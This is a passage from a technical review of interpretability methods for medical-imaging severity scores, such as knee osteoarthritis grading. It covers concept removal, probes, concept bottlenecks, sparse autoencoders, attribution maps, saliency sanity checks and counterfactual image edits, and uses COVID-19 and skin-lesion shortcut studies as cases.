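If the score's weights v stay fixed, removing age this way gives no more information than a graph of score against age. The removal changes the score by −(v·b)(A − Ā), where v·b equals Cov(f, A)/Var(A), the slope of the score on age. In the example where severity and age correlate at 0.5, b is (0.5, 1). Removing age would lower an 80-year-old's score by a full grade relative to a 60-year-old's, even though that network ignores age.

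Estimating b among patients with equally severe disease solves this problem. In the example, this gives (0, 1), and removing age leaves the score unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. It distinguishes removing a characteristic across all patients from removing it within each category of the task.

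Nobody observes severity directly, which makes a learned severity score hard to probe. If the researcher compares patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, b still contains any damage that the grade misses. Suppose Black patients do have more unrecorded knee damage, as Pierson's group believed. The activations would then differ by race at the same grade because the damage differs, and removing that difference would remove real disease from the score. It would be better to compare patients with the same cartilage readings from magnetic resonance images than patients with the same grade.

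### The largest removal study

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied removal to 230,697 chest radiographs from 60,518 patients at one Boston hospital. They trained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, on activations from six frozen networks. They then removed 24 patient characteristics, one at a time, retraining the classifier each time and measuring how much its AUC fell. The table shows three of these characteristics.

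| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Probes predicted sex more accurately than any other characteristic, but removing sex from the network's representation barely changed the classifier's performance. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding predicted the fall in performance much better than probe accuracy did, explaining 51 per cent of the variance. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect in the lungs, so removing it takes away part of what the classifier should detect. The resulting fall in performance is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

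The way the group measured use limits what these results imply for a severity score. Retraining lets the classifier replace the lost information with other activations, so a small fall shows only that the classifier could do without race, not that the original classifier ignored it. The removal was also linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered activations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

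The AUC can also hide an effect that would matter for a severity score. Suppose a knee score adds 0.3 grades for every man, half the patients are men, and severity is unrelated to sex and has a standard deviation of one grade. The score would have a correlation of 0.99 with severity, so removing sex would hardly improve its accuracy. But every man would score 0.3 grades higher than a woman with equally severe disease. For such a score, the researcher should keep v fixed and report the change in grades.

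Kim and colleagues also found that the classifiers' AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups. Removing race hardly changed this gap. Other researchers see a closer link between what a network encodes and how fairly it performs. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about age, race and sex in networks for chest, eye and skin images, and argues that this encoding leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing this by checking whether fairness worsens as a network encodes a characteristic more strongly. In Kim's comparison, one of the two networks whose accuracy fell most after removing race had the smallest racial gap, but with so few networks this is only weak evidence against a link.

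### Concept vectors

Researchers can also ask how the score responds to a named feature, or concept. A concept activation vector is the direction that best separates the activations of images with the feature, such as large spurs, from those without it. The researcher calculates how fast the score rises as the activations move in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇f(h)·w

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists the best-known version, TCAV, among methods that test a finished model with concepts chosen in advance. TCAV reports the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive. At the last layer this share is uninformative, because the sensitivity is v·w for every image and the share can only be 0 or 1. At earlier layers the sensitivity differs between images, but the share still measures only how consistently the feature raises the score, not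 by how much.

Most features of a clinical scale vary by degree. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) extends the method to measured quantities, so a researcher could use joint space width in millimetres instead of sorting knees into narrow and normal. If b is the average change in the last-layer activations per millimetre of narrowing, among knees with similar spurs, then v·b gives the effect in clinical units, as the number of grades the score rises per millimetre. If v·b were 0.4 and radiologists' grades rose by 0.8 per millimetre in the same knees, the network would be giving too little weight to narrowing.

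Koh and colleagues point out that, with any method that looks for concepts in an already trained network, it is unclear how to change one concept alone. A weighted sum of activations may predict narrowing well, but shifting the activations in the direction of its weights may also change how the network represents spurs or age, or produce a combination of activations that no real film would.

### Models that must predict named features first

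Koh's group avoided this problem by building the features into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named features from the image and then calculates the grade from those predictions alone. Their knee model used the same ten features as the probes. For joint training, they minimised

grade error + λ × (sum of the feature errors)

where λ sets how much the features count. They merged the two lowest Kellgren-Lawrence grades, so their scale ran from 0 to 3.

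The restriction did not make the grades less accurate. The root mean squared error was 0.418 with joint training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck's features also correlated more strongly with the radiologists' readings, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.72 for probes of the ordinary network. A user can correct a feature and see the grade change. Replacing two of the predicted features with the radiologists' values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

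Pierson's network also predicted features that radiologists had graded, but as outputs separate from the pain score. Koh's group notes that in such a design, changing a predicted feature doesn't affect the main output, so researchers can't use the features to find out what the score depends on.

A bottleneck guarantees only that the grade depends on ten numbers with clinical names. The number called "narrowing" could depend on the patient's age or on a hospital's marker. Koh's group acknowledges that a model that has learned such correlations can still predict the features accurately if the test data contain the same correlations. When they set λ to 0.01, replacing the predicted features with the radiologists' values made the grades slightly worse, probably because the predicted numbers contained information that their names did not describe.

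A bottleneck gave partial protection in an experiment with bird photographs. Koh's group pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48 per cent. On the original photographs, the same kind of bottleneck model misidentified only 20 per cent, so it probably relied on the backgrounds too, though less than the ordinary network did.

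A bottleneck is a sensible design for a score meant to reproduce the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, because the scale lists the features. It would not have worked for Pierson, who wanted to find painful damage that the standard features leave out.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes, concept vectors and bottlenecks all require someone to name the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being given names. It is a second network that rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions u₁ to u_n, with only a few in use for any one image:

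h ≈ u₀ + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_nu_n

The number of directions n is usually much larger than the number of activations, and most of the strengths z are zero for a given image. *PSF-Med* (2026), which studies why a medical model changes its answers when users reword a question, uses about 16,000 features, with about 77 active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

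For a learned score, putting this sum into f = v·h + d gives

f ≈ (v·u₀ + d) + z₁(v·u₁) + z₂(v·u₂) + … + z_n(v·u_n)

Each term is one feature's contribution to the score, measured in grades. A strongly active feature with v·u near zero is represented in the network but contributes almost nothing to the score.

Recent studies have applied the method to medical images, though not yet to this problem. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on MedCLIP, a model of chest radiographs and their reports. They found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret than MedCLIP's own activations, judging partly by names that another AI model generated. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the activations of medical foundation models with an R² of up to 0.941. Using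 only ten features, they kept up to 87.8 per cent of the models' performance on downstream tasks.

These results show that a short list of features can summarise much of what such a model represents. The generated names are guesses, so a radiologist would have to check whether the features match clinical signs. The results also do not concern a severity score. An R² of 0.941 leaves about 6 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a score could depend heavily on that part. A researcher should therefore check that the rebuilt activations give nearly the same scores as the originals.

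After that check, the method would suit Pierson's unanswered question. A researcher could list the features that raise the pain score most among knees of the same grade, and ask radiologists to describe the films in which each one is most active. If the films shared a lesion, the radiologists could define it and look for it in other patients, but if they shared a clinic's marker, the feature would be a shortcut.

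## Tracing the score to image features

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for variables in a network's activations. An attribution map, often called a heat map or saliency map, divides the network's output among the pixels or regions of the image and shows the result as a coloured overlay. Researchers can also edit the image, for example by removing a hospital's marker, and measure how much the score changes. Maps take less work, but edits test more directly whether the score depends on a feature.

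### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, divides the methods into those that remove parts of the image and those that use gradients. In occlusion, a method of the first kind, the researcher covers a small square of the film with grey, reruns the network and records how far the score falls, then repeats this with the square in every other position. The fall is measured in grades, so it is easy to read.

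But occlusion can miss features that substitute for one another. Suppose a network gives a knee a 2 whenever it detects a spur on either side of the joint. If the knee has a spur on each side, covering either one leaves the score at 2, so the map is blank at both. The network may also respond to the grey square itself, since it is a new object on the film.

Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as something else changes. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, it is popular because it is simple and does not require anyone to alter or retrain the network. It works on the last layer that still arranges its activations as a grid over the image. Let A_k(p) be the activation of feature k at grid position p, and let n be the number of positions. Then

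a_k = (1/n) Σ_p ∂f/∂A_k(p)

map(p) = max(0, Σ_k a_k·A_k(p))

In many networks, each activation in the list h from the previous section is the average of one feature over this grid, and the score is f = v·h + d. The weight a_k is then v_k/n. Before Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, the values in the map add up to f − d, the score minus a constant. Setting the negative values to zero hides the regions that lower the score, such as a wide, healthy joint space on one side of the knee.

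The map is also coarse. DenseNet-121 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the image shows 14 centimetres of the leg, each cell is 2 centimetres wide, several times the width of the joint space.

### Integrated gradients

A researcher could avoid the coarse grid by calculating the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. However, the gradient can be zero for a feature that determines the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. A knee score that levels off near grade 4 has the same problem, because its gradients are smallest for the most damaged knees.

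Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline image x′. It changes the baseline into the image in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. The attribution to pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The attributions add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

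Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off.

The recommended baseline is an image with no signal, such as a black one, for which the network's output is near zero. This suits a network that recognises objects, but a knee score of 0 means a healthy knee, and a black image doesn't show a knee. If the network gives the black image a score of 1.3, the attributions for a knee that scores 2.0 add up to only 0.7.

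A black baseline also affects which pixels can receive attribution. The factor x_i − x′_i is zero for a black pixel and small for a dark one. On a radiograph, the gap between the bones is darker than the bones, so most of the attribution for a narrow joint is likely to fall on the bone edges, even if the network responds to the width of the gap.

Sundararajan's group applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. In their example image, the attributions fell on what seemed to be lesions and were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. For dark lesions, such as small haemorrhages, the black baseline could also explain this pattern. A detector of dark spots gives a higher score when a spot is darker and its surroundings are brighter. As the image brightens from black, the spot's pixels would therefore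 lower the score and the surrounding pixels would raise it.

### Two models with the same score

Attributions can distinguish between models that give the same score. For example, model A calculates 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × marker, and model B calculates 0.8 × narrowing. If a film has a narrowing of 2 and the marker is present (coded as 1), both models give it a score of 1.6. With a baseline of zero for both features, the attributions for model A are 1.2 to narrowing and 0.4 to the marker, while model B's entire score is attributed to narrowing.

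Integrated gradients is linear, so the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The researcher can therefore treat A − B as a model and attribute its output, which gives (−0.4, 0.4). The contribution from narrowing that both models share cancels. Narrowing contributes 0.4 less to model A's score than to model B's, and the marker contributes 0.4 more.

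This result depends on the baseline. Suppose the researcher uses a healthy knee from the same hospital, which has the same marker.

| Baseline | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No narrowing, no marker | (1.2, 0.4) | (1.6, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| No narrowing, marker present | (1.2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |

The marker receives no attribution in the second row because it is the same in the film and the baseline. A researcher looking for shortcuts should therefore choose baselines from other hospitals and scanners. Model A's attributions correctly add up to 1.2, because the model gives the baseline a score of 0.4.

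Real networks take pixels as input rather than narrowing or markers, so the researcher adds up the attributions over a region, such as the joint or the corner with the marker. The same method could compare two retrained networks, or networks trained on the grades of two hospitals. It could also show which regions of a film account for the difference between Pierson's pain score and the output of a network trained to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The researcher would first have to put the two outputs on a common scale, for instance by regressing one on the other across many films, because subtracting grades from pain points is meaningless.

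A radiologist's grade has no gradient, so this method can't trace a disagreement between a network and a radiologist to image features. The closest substitute is to train a second network on that radiologist's grades and trace the difference between the two networks.

### Is there one correct attribution?

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution should have. For example, two networks that give the same output for every image should receive the same attributions, and a feature that the output does not depend on should receive none. Only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the image satisfy these two properties together with completeness and linearity. The straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally.

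However, methods that average over several paths also satisfy these requirements, and they can give different answers. Suppose a knee's score is the lesser of its values for spurs and narrowing, f = min(spurs, narrowing), with spurs at 1 and narrowing at 3. Integrated gradients follows the straight path from zero, where the spurs value is always smaller, so it gives spurs the whole score of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method raises one feature at a time, averages over every possible order, and gives each feature one half. Sundararajan's group, who use the same function, say that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

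A later review, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), reaches a similar judgement. It notes that several sets of requirements lead to integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for the method, but that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. A map can therefore meet every requirement and still answer a slightly different question from the researcher's.

### What a highlighted joint leaves open

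An attribution map shows which pixels affect the score, but not which property of those pixels matters. Suppose one network measures the gap between the bones, a second responds to the texture of the bone beside the gap, and a third estimates the patient's age from the density of the same bone. All three could produce a map with a bright band across the joint. Only the first uses a feature of the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, and the third has learned a shortcut. Pierson's heat map, which highlighted the joint, is compatible with any of them.

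Features that are spread over the whole image are even harder to see on a map. In skin images, the number of colours in a mole and the irregularity of its pigment occupy the same pixels, and the tint of the lighting affects every pixel. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes the same problem with microscope slides and adds that maps encourage confirmation bias, because a researcher who expects the network to use the tumour will be satisfied by a map that highlights it.

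Clinicians' ratings of maps do not solve this problem, because a map that looks reasonable to a clinician is weak evidence about what the network used. For *PulmoX-Net*, a recent network for chest radiographs, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. They judged that 95 per cent matched the expected region completely or partly, but 9 per cent visibly highlighted an artefact. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so some of its correct answers may have depended on artefacts.

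### Testing the maps

A map could also misrepresent the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and regenerating the map. They did this for all the weights at once, for progressively more layers, and for one layer at a time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes cannot describe what the trained network learned. In a second test, they compared the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels.

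They measured the similarity between maps with rank correlation and two measures of image structure. According to the summary in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training labels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so its failure does not necessarily count against ordinary Grad-CAM.

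*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a map may highlight it whether or not the network has been trained, because nothing else is there. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave clearly different maps for a random network.

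This is a good reply to the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. It is less reassuring for knee films, where the joint is always near the centre and the relevant features overlap. Even if a map can be used to distinguish a digit from a shape beside it, it may not be usable to distinguish joint width from bone texture. Researchers can run the weight test on their own films. If the random network's map also highlights the joint, the trained network's map is poor evidence that the network learned to use the joint.

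Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency-map methods on medical images. They examined how well the maps located abnormalities and whether they stayed the same when the team retrained the network or used a different type of network. All eight methods failed at least one criterion, and all located abnormalities less well than networks trained for that purpose. Most were also less repeatable than those networks.

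Some of these failures could come from the network rather than the map. If a network detects pneumonia from a marker, a correct map will miss the pneumonia. Sundararajan's group had already found that no empirical test they could think of separated a faulty map from a faulty network. Repeatability tests have the same problem, because two retrained networks can give similar scores while using different features, and their maps should then differ. If the goal is to find a lesion, the advice of Arun and colleagues to train a network for that task is sound whichever is at fault. The weight test is fairer for learning what a score depends on, because it doesn't assume that the network uses the lesion.

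### What attributions fail to predict

Researchers usually want to know both where the score came from and how it would change if the joint were narrower or the marker were gone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that no complete and linear attribution method can be relied on to answer the second question. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. If the network could be any function in a moderately rich class, users of these methods cannot be sure of predicting its behaviour better than by random guessing, unless they add strong assumptions about the data or the training. The same holds for using attributions to identify shortcuts.

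Suppose a network's score depends only on narrowing, and is 0 with no narrowing, 2.0 at 1 millimetre and 1.6 at 2 millimetres. With no narrowing as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution at 2 millimetres to be 1.6. This suggests that further narrowing would raise the score, although the score is falling. Model B, which calculates 0.8 × narrowing, has the same attribution at 2 millimetres, but its score is rising. The attribution measures the total change in score from the baseline, so it doesn't show how the score would respond to slightly more narrowing.

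The theorems allow exceptions, since in a model known to be linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the change in that feature gives the exact slope. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a simple list of attributions cannot describe a highly non-linear function. More troubling, it proves that attributions to single features also fail for very simple functions if some features are correlated. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead. In a knee film, the pixels along the two edges of the joint could form one group, since no single pixel shows the width. The group's attribution would still not separate the effect of width from that of texture.

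### Editing the image

Researchers can directly test how a network responds to a change in an image by making the change and running the network again. The simplest edit is to mask a region or to inpaint it, which means filling it with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. A researcher could remove the marker from 200 knee films and report the average change in grades. If the researcher instead removes the joint and leaves only the borders, a valid score should lose nearly all its ability to rank knees by severity. In work that DeGrave describes, networks for detecting COVID-19 remained accurate when given only the borders of chest radiographs.

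On Borsboom's causal account of validity, a score measures disease severity only if differences in severity cause differences in the score. Editing an image tests only the last step in that causal chain, from the pixels to the model's output, and not whether worse disease produces those pixels.

A counterfactual image is a version of the film made to test how changing one feature affects the score. Researchers can edit the film by hand, or they can train a generative network to produce a realistic version that receives a different score and then ask clinicians what changed. The second approach can reveal features that nobody thought to edit.

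### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 radiographs

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee combined maps, generated images and manual edits. They built their training data as several groups had early in the pandemic, using 408 radiographs of patients with COVID-19, mostly from figures in publications, and 112,120 radiographs of other patients from one US hospital. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

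The network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, according to the fuller account in DeGrave's thesis. A network trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the first network's sources.

The researchers made the maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The baselines were radiographs of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

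They then trained a pair of generative networks, one to make negative radiographs look positive and one to do the reverse. A separate network checked whether the results looked real, and the pair was also trained so that converting an image and then converting it back restored the original. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as expected from the disease, but also different markers and borders. These changes show how the two sets of images differ, but don't on their own show which differences the detector uses. When the researchers gave the generated images to the detector, it reliably assigned them to the class they had been converted to, so the changes included most of what it used.

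The manual edits gave the clearest results. The researchers swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. The table lists the output in log odds, with the corresponding probabilities in the last column.

| Radiograph | Before exchange | After exchange | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −13.86 | −0.01 | From one in a million to about 50% |
| Positive | 10.00 | 4.37 | From over 99.9% to about 99% |

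As a control, the researchers exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's output as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative radiograph into the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5. Both edits had the same effects on a random sample of radiographs.

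The marker clearly affected the output, but the positive image stayed positive without its own marker, so the network must also have used other features. A further experiment in DeGrave's thesis supports this. When the researchers cropped the images to the central 75 per cent and retrained the network, it did no better at other hospitals. They suggest that many shortcuts carried the same information and that the network relied on others once the markers were gone. Training on positive and negative images from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period helped more. It raised the AUC on the US-based dataset from 0.70 to 0.80, although the new training set was only about a twentieth as large.

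Several groups had built detectors from similar data and published one to three maps each without noticing a shortcut. DeGrave's group recommends examining maps across a whole sample of images. It also warns that a model can perform well at another hospital and still rely on shortcuts, because some, such as signs of the patient's sex, can predict the diagnosis there too.

Such extreme conditions would be rare for a severity score trained on a single cohort, since each clinic contributes knees of several grades. The marker exchange works just as well in that case. A researcher could swap markers between clinics, measure how much the grades change, and compare that change with the effect of random patches.

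### Five skin-image classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated a competition winner. The researchers did not decide in advance what to edit in the skin images.

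For each classifier, the researchers trained generative networks to turn an image into a benign and a malignant version of itself. The training rewarded edited images that looked real, received the intended output from the classifier and could be converted back. An earlier version of the method also rewarded resemblance to other images with the intended output. The researchers removed that incentive, which could introduce changes that did not affect the classifier's output.

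Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier had guided the edit. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list to use for the rest. In total, the dermatologists judged edits of 100 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) and 92 ordinary photographs.

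Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference between the benign and malignant versions for every classifier. The malignant version usually had the darker pigment, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, on dermatoscope images, which it had not been trained on. The dermatologists also noted changes in the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness. The same change could make one classifier's output more malignant and another's more benign.

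To check the finding about pinkness, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images using a formula that changed nothing else. Making the images pinker moved the output of the classifier DeepDerm toward benign and that of the app Scanoma toward malignant, as the generated images had suggested. The largest shift for any classifier was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most other features have no formula that changes them alone, so the dermatologists' descriptions of those features remain untested.

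How often a feature changed is also a poor guide to how much it matters, because a frequent change may have little effect and a change too subtle for a dermatologist to notice may have a large one. The 92 photographs were also selected from a dataset of 889, and each had to yield edits without visible faults for all five classifiers.

Newer studies use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes one that adds or removes signs of disease in retinal images while preserving the structure of the patient's eye. Experts could not tell its colour photographs from real ones, but they identified its cross-sectional retinal scans as generated more often than chance. The model works with healthy and diseased categories, so it is unclear how well such edits would follow the smaller steps of a severity scale. The pathology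 study uses a diffusion model, MoPaDi, to reveal features associated with classifiers' predictions on cancer slides.

The method should be adaptable to grades, because DeGrave's generative networks already target one of ten output ranges. For a knee score, they could target 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and radiologists could grade the edited films as well as describe them. If the learned score rose by a full grade while the radiologists' grades stayed the same, the scoring network would be responding to something the radiologists do not count when grading. For Pierson's network, the generative networks could be trained to raise the pain score while holding the output of a grade-trained network constant, which would concentrate the edits on whatever the pain score adds to the grade.

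### Edits that change several features together

An edit can mislead if it changes more than the researcher notices. In the example of models A and B, suppose a generative network was trained on data in which narrow joints usually appeared on films with the marker. When the network narrows a joint by one unit, it also adds a faint marker that counts as a full one, but the researcher sees only the narrowing.

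| Edit | Change in model A | Change in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing by 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Marker added | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The last row alone would make model A seem more sensitive to narrowing than the other model, although it is less sensitive. Making each edit separately as well as together avoids this mistake here. In a real network, the combined effect may also differ from the sum of the separate effects, for example if the marker affects the score only in narrow joints.

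Making generated images realistic does not prevent this error and can make it worse. A generative network learns which features occur together, so a convincing picture of a more arthritic knee may also show an older patient's bone. In DeGrave's skin study, darker-looking background skin was the second most frequent change in ordinary photographs and was associated with malignant outputs. The generated images could not show whether this change represented darker skin or dimmer lighting. The difference matters because a better photograph would fix dim lighting, but a classifier that treats dark skin itself as a sign of cancer needs different training.

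Manual edits have their own side effects. Moving the bones closer together to narrow a joint leaves a seam, shifts the outline of the leg and may blur the bone's texture. The researcher can estimate these effects with a sham edit, which uses the same software to move the bones and then return them to their original position. If the sham edit raises the score by 0.2 grades and the real one raises it by 0.5, the narrower joint probably accounts for only about 0.3. Measuring joint width, bone density and spur size on each edited film would show whether the edit changed more than the width.
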